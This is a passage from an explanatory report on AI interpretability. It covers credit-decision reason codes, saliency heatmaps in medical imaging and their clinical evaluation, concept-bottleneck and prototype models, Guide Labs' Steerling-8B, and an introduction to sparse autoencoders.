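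To establish that, a lender needs a test of faithfulness, and these tests disagree too. Shanklin and colleagues compare three and prove that any two can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. One, sufficiency, measures whether the model gives nearly the same output with only the named factors. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how far the output falls without them.

Suppose an applicant's risk score rises by 0.8 for a missed payment, high utilisation or both, and by 0.1 for several recent loan applications. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.9. A letter that names only the missed payment does well on sufficiency, because that problem alone produces a score of 0.8. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because high utilisation keeps the score at 0.9 when the missed payment is removed. A letter that names only the recent applications does better on comprehensiveness, because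 removing them lowers the score by 0.1, even though they are the least important problem.

Shanklin and colleagues also give an example in which the Wells Fargo procedure omits a decisive factor. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally between history and utilisation, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the applicant was 3.5 above the threshold, correcting the utilisation alone would reverse the refusal, because it would lower the log-odds by 4, while correcting either named factor alone would not. The letter would give an applicant whose utilisation was wrong on the credit file no reason to check it.

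Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in the previous one, where a missed payment and high utilisation would both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues accept that they have no rule to replace the Shapley ranking. They are more definite about the baseline, which they say should be someone close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving them. Nair and colleagues' method allows this, but their illustration uses a reference profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

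### Whether an approximate reason is enough

A lender could reply that a letter does not need to reproduce the model's computation. US law requires the principal reasons, but not their sizes or how they affected the decision, so a small error in the scores is harmless unless it changes which factors the letter names. If the top scores are 3, 2.5 and 1, an error of 0.2 does not change which reasons appear in a letter that gives two. A fixed procedure also means that applicants with the same record get the same reasons, auditors can reproduce them, and someone who reads "missed payments" can check the credit file for a mistake.

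This is a good defence of numerical approximation. It is weaker for choices that change the list itself, such as the baseline or the grouping of inputs, because a procedure can be stable and still omit the same decisive factor every time. The defence also fails if the letter hides discrimination, since the law relies on truthful reasons to deter it. A lender could recompute a sample of refusals with several reasonable baselines, correct one factor at a time, and count how often the named reasons change. If the reasons rarely change, the choice of method matters little for those applicants, even if the methods disagree more widely.

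### Trees, scorecards and deep networks

Most of this experience probably comes from models that are not deep networks. In 2025, European supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, 10 of which used AI for credit scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks mainly used models based on decision trees for scoring, and used neural networks mainly to detect fraud. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that none used generative AI for credit scoring, and gives cost, development time and trustworthiness as reasons. The supervisors caution against generalising from so few banks, but the pattern matches the UK survey, in which gradient boosting was the most common type of model across financial services.

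Even tree models may be uncommon in lending. According to the ECB, the 10 banks make up about 67% of the significant institutions that reported using AI credit scoring in production, which implies a total of about 15. Its annual data covers 110 significant institutions. The rest presumably still use traditional scorecards and statistical models, or models they do not count as AI, and several of the 13 banks ran AI alongside their older tools. These figures cover large European banks, and American lenders may differ. Shanklin and colleagues say only that US creditors have long used scorecards and have recently begun to use more complex models too.

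SHAP adds little to scorecards, because the points lost on each input are already visible. For tree models, TreeSHAP avoids the sampling error of Kernel SHAP, and applicants can recognise the names of the inputs. Lenders can also simplify the model, for instance by requiring that an extra missed payment never improves a score. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* found that such constraints had a relatively small effect on the Shapley values, so lenders may be able to make their models easier to defend without greatly changing the reasons they give applicants.

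The ECB reports that people make most credit decisions with the model's support, although some banks automate small retail loans. Explanations can therefore reach loan officers as well as applicants. Explanations of the neural networks at these banks have a different audience, since an investigator follows up a fraud model's alerts and nobody has to turn its output into reasons for refusing a borrower.

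## Heatmaps in medical imaging

Networks that analyze medical scans are a better test of post hoc explanation than most credit models because they are deep. Their inputs are also harder to use in an explanation, since a single pixel, unlike a column of missed payments, means nothing on its own. A heatmap shows a doctor which regions of the scan influenced the network's output, but not what the network detected there.

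### From gradients to Grad-CAM

The simplest kind of heatmap, gradient saliency, shows how sensitive an output is to each pixel. If *S* is the network's score for pneumonia and *xᵢ* is the brightness of pixel *i*, the pixel's value in the map is the gradient

∂*S* / ∂*xᵢ*

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.03, the gradient at that pixel is about 3. A high gradient means the score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel, but the pixel may not show disease. Gradient maps tend to look speckled. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the speckling by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their maps.

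Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a method that scores regions instead of pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that records where its pattern appears. In the last convolutional layer the patterns can be as complex as parts of objects, and the grid still preserves their positions. Grad-CAM uses this layer as follows:

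1. Run the image through the network and record the layer's feature maps, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score *y* for the chosen diagnosis with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradients over the *Z* cells of each map, which gives map *k* a single weight: αₖ = (1 / *Z*) Σ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results and replace negative values with zero: heatmap(*i*, *j*) = ReLU( Σ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) )
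5. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

For example, a layer might have two feature maps of four cells each. If the gradients for the first map are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, its weight is their mean, 0.5. If the gradients for the second are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, its weight is −0.25.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
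| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |

The heatmap highlights the top left of the image. The top right counted against the diagnosis, but the heatmap shows it the same way as a region that had no effect. The heatmap's grid is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 × 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels, which could contain a small lung nodule.

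To check whether Grad-CAM's heatmaps reflect what affects the network's output, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and measured how much the network's score changed. Grad-CAM's ranking of the patches had a correlation of 0.254 with the ranking by score change, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older method, but it is a weak basis for trusting any single map.

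### Randomising the network

A heatmap can look convincing because it traces the outline of whatever is in the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and comparing the new heatmaps with the original. If the map barely changes, it cannot be explaining anything the network learned.

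In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, its predictions were no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses on CT scans are random, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods' maps to get finer detail. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in discarding negative gradients at each ReLU in the backward pass. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the signs of its scores no longer matched the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible, and a viewer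 might not have noticed the difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. Its experiments used images of two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object when the network had learned the task and gave a visibly different map when the weights were random. It therefore passed the check, as did the plain gradient. This objection makes failing the check weaker evidence against a method, but passing is no more informative than before, because a method can respond to the weights and still give a poor account of what the network does with them.

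### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps highlight the areas where radiologists see disease. They trained networks of three designs to recognise ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and applied seven heatmap methods. Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test images to provide the reference. A separate group of radiologists also outlined them, because experts disagree with one another and a heatmap should not have to match the reference more closely than another radiologist would.

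One measure was the same overlap score that network dissection uses. The other, the hit rate, was how often the hottest point fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average it was 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on hit rate. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% on overlap, and was generally wider for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, by 56.1% for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

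The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the hottest point of the heatmap was on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either the network was using something else in the image or the heatmap misrepresented what the network used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It measures agreement with radiologists, and a faithful heatmap of a badly trained network should disagree with them.

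*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) comes closer to testing faithfulness. Its experiment kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a heatmap scored highest and recorded the network's prediction as the fraction kept grew. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random selection of the image, although its maps looked more focused than those of higher-scoring methods. The paper recommends caution with the metric because it conflicts with visual judgement, which is an odd reason because Adebayo and colleagues showed how misleading visual judgement can be. A better reason is that an X-ray with most of its area removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be hard to interpret.

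Even a crude heatmap may help flag errors. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that four algorithms diagnosed colorectal polyps more accurately when the heatmap covered more of the polyp. A doctor could treat a map that misses the polyp as a warning. But Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the network was more confident, so a confidence score alone might give much of the same warning.

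### Whether heatmaps help clinicians

Doctors need some protection against an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists saw no explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a heatmap would have exposed the errors.

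Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Each clinician was to assess two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, and in three of those six the model had a built-in bias. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

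The table gives the accuracy in each condition, along with results from Jin and colleagues, who had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans.

| Test | Clinicians alone | With AI | With AI and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Jin and colleagues | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

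With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians had lost. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even the top of that range would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. A heatmap can correctly show what a network relies on and still not help the person reading it. In this study, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

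In the broader literature, studies report that explanations improve trust and decisions more often than safety. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of them using heatmaps or other attribution methods. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. Of the 34 that assessed decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Six studies directly tested safety, for instance by including wrong predictions. Only two of these found a benefit, and neither relied on ordinary heatmaps. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

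Some of the positive results also credit explanations with gains that came from the AI's prediction. The review counts the experiment by Jin and colleagues as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that gain came from the prediction. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps made no statistically significant difference, and 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed in response to them got worse. Ud Din and colleagues make this point themselves when they discuss the stronger studies. They also describe an experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues with 28 clinicians, whose accuracy in diagnosing breast cancer fell as the explanations became more detailed. Ud Din and colleagues complain that the field lacks randomised trials but overlook the one by Jabbour and colleagues, although it was a survey with written cases, not a trial on a hospital ward.

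More recent results have the same weakness. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once before they saw the heatmaps, and the heatmaps showed where the network had found a tumour. The gain could therefore have come from the second look or from the network's prediction. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would need to vary the order and include a group that sees the prediction without the heatmap.

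### What authorised devices show their users

Many doctors who use AI on scans will not see an explanation. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined 104 imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. All of them were based on deep learning, so these figures, unlike those from the bank surveys, concern deep networks specifically. Triage products made up 59%. They move suspicious scans up a doctor's reading list without marking the image, so the most common type of explanation across all products was "none".

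Most products that offered something more showed a location. Five described findings in words, such as "round", five gave measurements, one retrieved similar cases, and none offered counterfactuals. But McNamara and colleagues count both bounding boxes and heatmaps as "localisation", which makes explanation look more common than it probably is.

Developers train a network to draw boxes around lung nodules, using scans where radiologists have marked the lesions. A doctor can usefully check a box against the scan, but the box is the network's output and doesn't explain why the network put it there. The box would look the same whether the network responded to the nodule's shape or to a surgical clip beside it, and an explanation of the network's reasoning would have to distinguish these cases.

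Coloured maps can cause the same confusion. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that overlaid X-rays with colours in an emergency department during the first wave of COVID-19. Ud Din and colleagues list it as a real-world test of Grad-CAM. However, the colours were the algorithm's predictions of the probability of pneumonia at each place, and its developers had trained it with 22,000 annotations by radiologists. The deployment is therefore not evidence for or against Grad-CAM. On this reference's scale, some heatmaps have probably reached live use in a product, but the published counts do not show how many of them explain a network's output.

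Documentation of AI medical devices is often thin. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 devices. More than half lacked a reported training sample size, and 95.5% lacked information on demographic representation. Only six had reported data from randomised trials. The title of a later census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), gives its main result. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored 14 medical imaging products on the information their makers had published, and the scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. The makers of five of the products disclosed where their training data came from.

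Regulators are mainly trying to improve this kind of transparency, through expectations that manufacturers could meet without producing heatmaps. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, includes an example model card for a medical device. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it encourages manufacturers to write clear labels that explain what the AI does and its limits. The draft is nonbinding, and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026. In the EU, *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (2026) records a proposal that device law should specify what manufacturers tell users, including the types of training data and any limits on explainability.

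### False reassurance or a way to find shortcuts

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current methods can't reliably support decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing a model thoroughly on data from where it was developed and from elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Much of the difficulty is that the doctor has to supply the reason a heatmap highlights a region. If the lower left lung is highlighted, a doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably assume that the network detected pneumonia there. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021).

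Defenders of heatmaps make a narrower claim. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (2023) considers saliency maps well suited to finding out that a model relies on the wrong thing, though it concedes that they do not truly explain the model. In its example, heatmaps showed that some models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays used areas outside the lungs, including the marker that technicians add when they use a portable machine. Staff tend to use portable machines for sicker patients, so the marker predicts a bad outcome without indicating anything about the lungs. Researchers at the University of Washington likewise found that COVID-19 models relied on text markers and the patient's position, as CLP Magazine reported in 2021.

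Selvaraju and colleagues had already shown how a developer can act on such a discovery. Their network for telling doctors from nurses in photographs relied on faces and hairstyles, because 78% of the doctors in its training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, and accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Counting the men and women in the training images would also have revealed the imbalance, but without the heatmaps someone would first have had to think of checking gender.

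The two sides mostly have different users in mind. A developer can compare hundreds of heatmaps, notice that many highlight a corner marker, cover the marker and measure whether the predictions change. A doctor has little time and only one patient's heatmap to look at. The results from Jabbour and colleagues suggest that even an obviously irrelevant highlight may not change the doctor's mind, so the critics have the better evidence about bedside use.

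Their alternative, external validation, catches a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. If both hospitals put the same marker on portable X-rays, a model that relies on the marker could do well at both. A heatmap might reveal this shortcut if the marker is away from the lungs. It would help much less with a network that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain doctors insert to treat it, because the drain lies over the area where a radiologist would look anyway. To find that shortcut, a developer would have to test the network separately on patients who have not yet had a drain.

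## Models built to be interpretable

Intrinsic methods are meant to avoid the guesswork of interpreting a heatmap by changing the network itself, so that it must compute its answer from something a person can understand. For images, the best-known designs use either named concepts or stored examples.

### Predicting through named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two parts. One part, *g*, turns the input *x* into scores for concepts that people chose in advance. The other, *f*, computes the answer from those scores alone:

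*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Suppose such a model grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 by adding 1.5 × joint narrowing, 1.0 × bone spur and 0.5 × calcification. On one X-ray it scores these concepts 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.05 = 2.15, or grade 2. A radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, which lowers the result to 1.25, or grade 1.

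Koh and colleagues tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts each. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a busy radiologist would make them, or make them correctly.

The second part of the model can still be opaque. In the knee experiment, *f* was itself a small neural network, and when the researchers replaced it with a weighted sum like the one above, corrections helped less. They could not explain why. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a general problem in which developers either leave the step from concepts to answer as a black box or simplify it and lose accuracy. The paper proposes training small decision trees to imitate that step.

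### Classifying by resemblance

A prototype network needs no concept labels. The image classifier ProtoPNet stores patches from its training images as prototypes for each class. It compares every patch of a new photograph with every prototype, keeps the highest similarity score for each prototype, and adds up the weighted scores for each class. Suppose a bird scores 3 and 4 on the beak and wing prototypes of one species, and 3.5 and 1 on the beak and crown prototypes of another. With equal weights, the totals are 7 and 4.5, so the network predicts the first species. The user can view each prototype beside the patch that matched it.

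But the network measures resemblance between activations, which may differ from the resemblance a person sees. Two wings may look alike to a birdwatcher because of their bars when the network matched them on colour or texture, so the user still has to guess the reason for the match, as with a heatmap. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) combines prototypes with concepts to make it easier to check what the network has learned for each concept. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) adds prototypes to networks that classify molecules. La Rosa also gives image classifiers a memory of examples that users can inspect.

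### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, who also helped develop ProtoPNet, made the best-known argument for interpretable models in 2019. She argued that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of loan applicants, one applicant in ten gets an explanation of a decision the model didn't make, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

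Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, especially on data with meaningful columns. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well. Rudin therefore proposes not using a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

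The first part of the argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which fit a simple copy of the model. Exact Shapley values do not rely on such a copy, but they have the baseline problems described earlier. The second part is a claim about accuracy, which researchers have to test task by task, and COMPAS provides little evidence about deep networks. Concept bottlenecks provide a better test. Koh and colleagues compared them with ordinary networks on the knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues made the comparison for text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024).

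| Task | Error with concepts | Error of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis, in grades | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Bird species | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| Bird species, backgrounds switched | 48.2% | 62.7% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 1.9% | 2.2% |

The knee result supports Rudin's position most strongly, but it probably depends on the task. Radiologists define the arthritis grade by features such as narrowing and bone spurs, so the concepts contain nearly everything the model needs. The model using these concepts matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. Bird species are not defined by such a list, and using concepts to identify them lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

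The third row comes from an experiment in which each species had one type of background in training and a different one in the test. The concept model relied less on the background because many species share a concept such as "black wings". A hospital worried about shortcuts might accept a small loss of accuracy to reduce this reliance, but Rudin's rule doesn't specify how large a loss is acceptable.

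Rudin is optimistic because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Researchers have confirmed that such sets of models can be large, but a large set doesn't necessarily contain a readable model, or one that anyone can find with reasonable effort.

### Leaks, labels and designs that stalled

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. For example, a network might score "black wings" at 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this concept leakage. It makes explanations incomplete, and it can make corrections harmful, because a person who changes the score to 1 erases that difference.

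Some of the accuracy in the table may come from leakage. Koh and colleagues got the 19.9% error on birds by training the model's two parts together, which lets the network adjust its concepts to suit the final task. When they trained the second part separately on the true concept labels, the error rose to 24.0%. In a knee model trained with too little weight on concept accuracy, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate.

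*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Its evidence comes from post hoc methods, which have faithfulness problems of their own, so it is grounds for suspicion rather than proof.

The other obstacle is labeling. Each bird photograph has 112 attributes, so fewer than 12,000 images need 1.3 million labels. These labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) attribute the limited adoption of these models to hand-written concepts and lower accuracy. They had the language model GPT-3 write the concepts and used CLIP, a model that matches text to images, to score them. This saves a great deal of work, but it means nobody has checked each label against its image.

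Other designs never became practical at scale. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues promoted in 2017, group neurons so that each group represents an object or part along with properties such as its position and angle. They did very well on handwritten digits, but on complicated photographs they were slower and less accurate than ordinary networks.

### Language models with few connections

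It is hard to list in advance every concept a language model might need. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the model's connections and lets it learn its own concepts. After each training step, the algorithm sets all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

Researchers at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes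 double from single, and an attention module copies that distinction to the end of the string.

One circuit was clear enough that a mistake could be predicted from it. To tell whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so a long nested list should look like a short flat one. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is much stronger evidence for an interpretation than a plausible description of a neuron.

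Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because these seemed simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that many single weights in such models have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary models. That may speed up the analysis, but it doesn't reduce the computing needed to run the models. OpenAI has released the models and code, but the method remains a research prototype.

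### Adding concepts to language models

A concept layer needs much less computing. Sun and colleagues added one to existing language models and used ChatGPT to generate concepts for each class of text. Labeling every text with a language model would have taken 267 million queries for their largest dataset, so they used a model that needs less computing to score how similar each text is to each concept.

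Their results in the table also depend on a more questionable step. Before training, they set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text. For example, "slow service" is a concept for negative reviews, so its score becomes zero for a positive restaurant review that complains about slow service. The layer therefore learns partly to predict the text's class rather than whether the text mentions the concept, which is close to building in leakage. Without this step, the error on film reviews was 9.9%, compared with 5.4% for the ordinary model.

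*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses a concept layer to control the proteins a model generates. Newer designs try to avoid fixed lists of concepts. For example, *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lets a text model learn its own concept dimensions at several layers. Someone then has to work out what those dimensions mean, as with sparse autoencoders, a post hoc method for finding concepts.

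### Guide Labs and Steerling-8B

The start-up Guide Labs has built the largest of these models. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the release of its weights in February. The model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It writes by filling in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens, and just before the output a concept module rebuilds each activation as a sum:

activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

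*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has about 33,700 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones, which it learned by itself. The model's final step only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible next token splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the residual. This split explains only the final step. How the earlier layers compute which concepts are active is as opaque as in any other transformer, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

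The company reports that named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the output, or 89.3% after training to follow instructions. If named concepts contribute 2 units to a token's score, unnamed concepts 5 and the residual 1, the reported share is 7/8, or 87.5%, although named concepts contribute only a quarter of the score. After the instruction training, the company's measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, so the two kinds became harder to separate.

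An automated pipeline named the concepts and labelled the training text. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most associated with each of 100 concepts. People recognised a concept in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, people rated the pipeline's names slightly above names that other people had written. The names are therefore often sensible, but these tests only check how well they fit the labelled text, so the trained model may not use each concept in that sense.

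#### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module and concluded that it reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. Their benchmark tables compare the full-sized model, Steerling-8B, with other developers' models but not with a version that lacks the module. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, above LLaMA2 7B at 48.2 but below LLaDA 8B, which also writes by filling in blanks and scores 61.8 with about twice the computing. After instruction training, the gap with LLaDA is wider, at 33.6 against 54.7 on a different set of tests. The concept module is probably not the only cause, since Guide Labs also found that it had trained the model on too little mathematics and code and had hidden too much of the text during training.

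The models used for comparison are all several generations old, so Rudin's condition of equal performance is far from met for general-purpose language models. Her objection to unfaithful explanations still applies to them. For a narrow decision such as whether to approve a loan, a lender can avoid the problem by not using a language model.

The model's other selling point is steering, which means strengthening or weakening a concept to change the output. At first, steering had no effect for about a third of the less common concepts, so Guide Labs had to train the model specifically to respond to it. Steering then scored 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the strength of the concept with the quality of the text. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version. The exact formula for the last step did not make the model easier to control than an ordinary instruction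 did.

#### Clarity

Guide Labs launched Clarity, a chatbot that runs on Steerling-8B, on 3 June 2026. Plant and Guo (2026) describe it in *Introducing Clarity* as an invitation-only research preview. Users can click on a passage to see the concepts behind it and similar passages from the training data, though similarity does not show that the model learned the answer from those passages. In one demonstration, suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" changes a description of a computer scientist from male to gender-neutral. Plant and Guo say this makes them more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring, but one rewritten paragraph is not evidence of how it would rank applicants.

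Steerling-8B has gone further toward deployment than the other language models here because its weights are public and Clarity is running, and it is arguably in live use in a product. The launch post invites companies to become partners, but neither the post nor the technical report names a customer.

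## Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Like Steerling-8B, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns concepts that nobody has named, but researchers can train it on an existing network, including a model used in commercial products.

### Why one neuron can have several jobs

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which depends on geometry. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can represent three concepts if the directions overlap:

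| Concept in the text | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Passwords | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each concept has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two, but neither neuron represents a single concept, and the first neuron changes for all three. Thousands of neurons allow a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so the overlap between any two can be small. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. If a text contains both recipes and passwords, the activations add up to −1 and 0, and it is harder to tell which concepts the text contains.

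### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to recover the concepts from the mixture. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of scores *f*, and the decoder uses the scores to rebuild the activation:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*), *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are biases. Each column of *D* is a direction in activation space, which researchers call a feature. During training the original model stays fixed, and the SAE adjusts its own weights to reduce the loss

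‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its weight. Researchers must also limit the length of the columns of *D*, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making every score tiny and every column long.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions in the table, with no biases and λ = 0.1. It computes each feature's score the way a ReLU neuron computes its output, using the feature's direction as the weights.

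| Text about | Activation | Scores for bridges, recipes, passwords | Rebuilt activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Recipes and passwords | (−1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 |

The SAE identifies the right concepts in both cases but gets their strengths wrong when two appear together. Without the penalty, it could reconstruct the original numbers perfectly by copying them, but this would not explain them.

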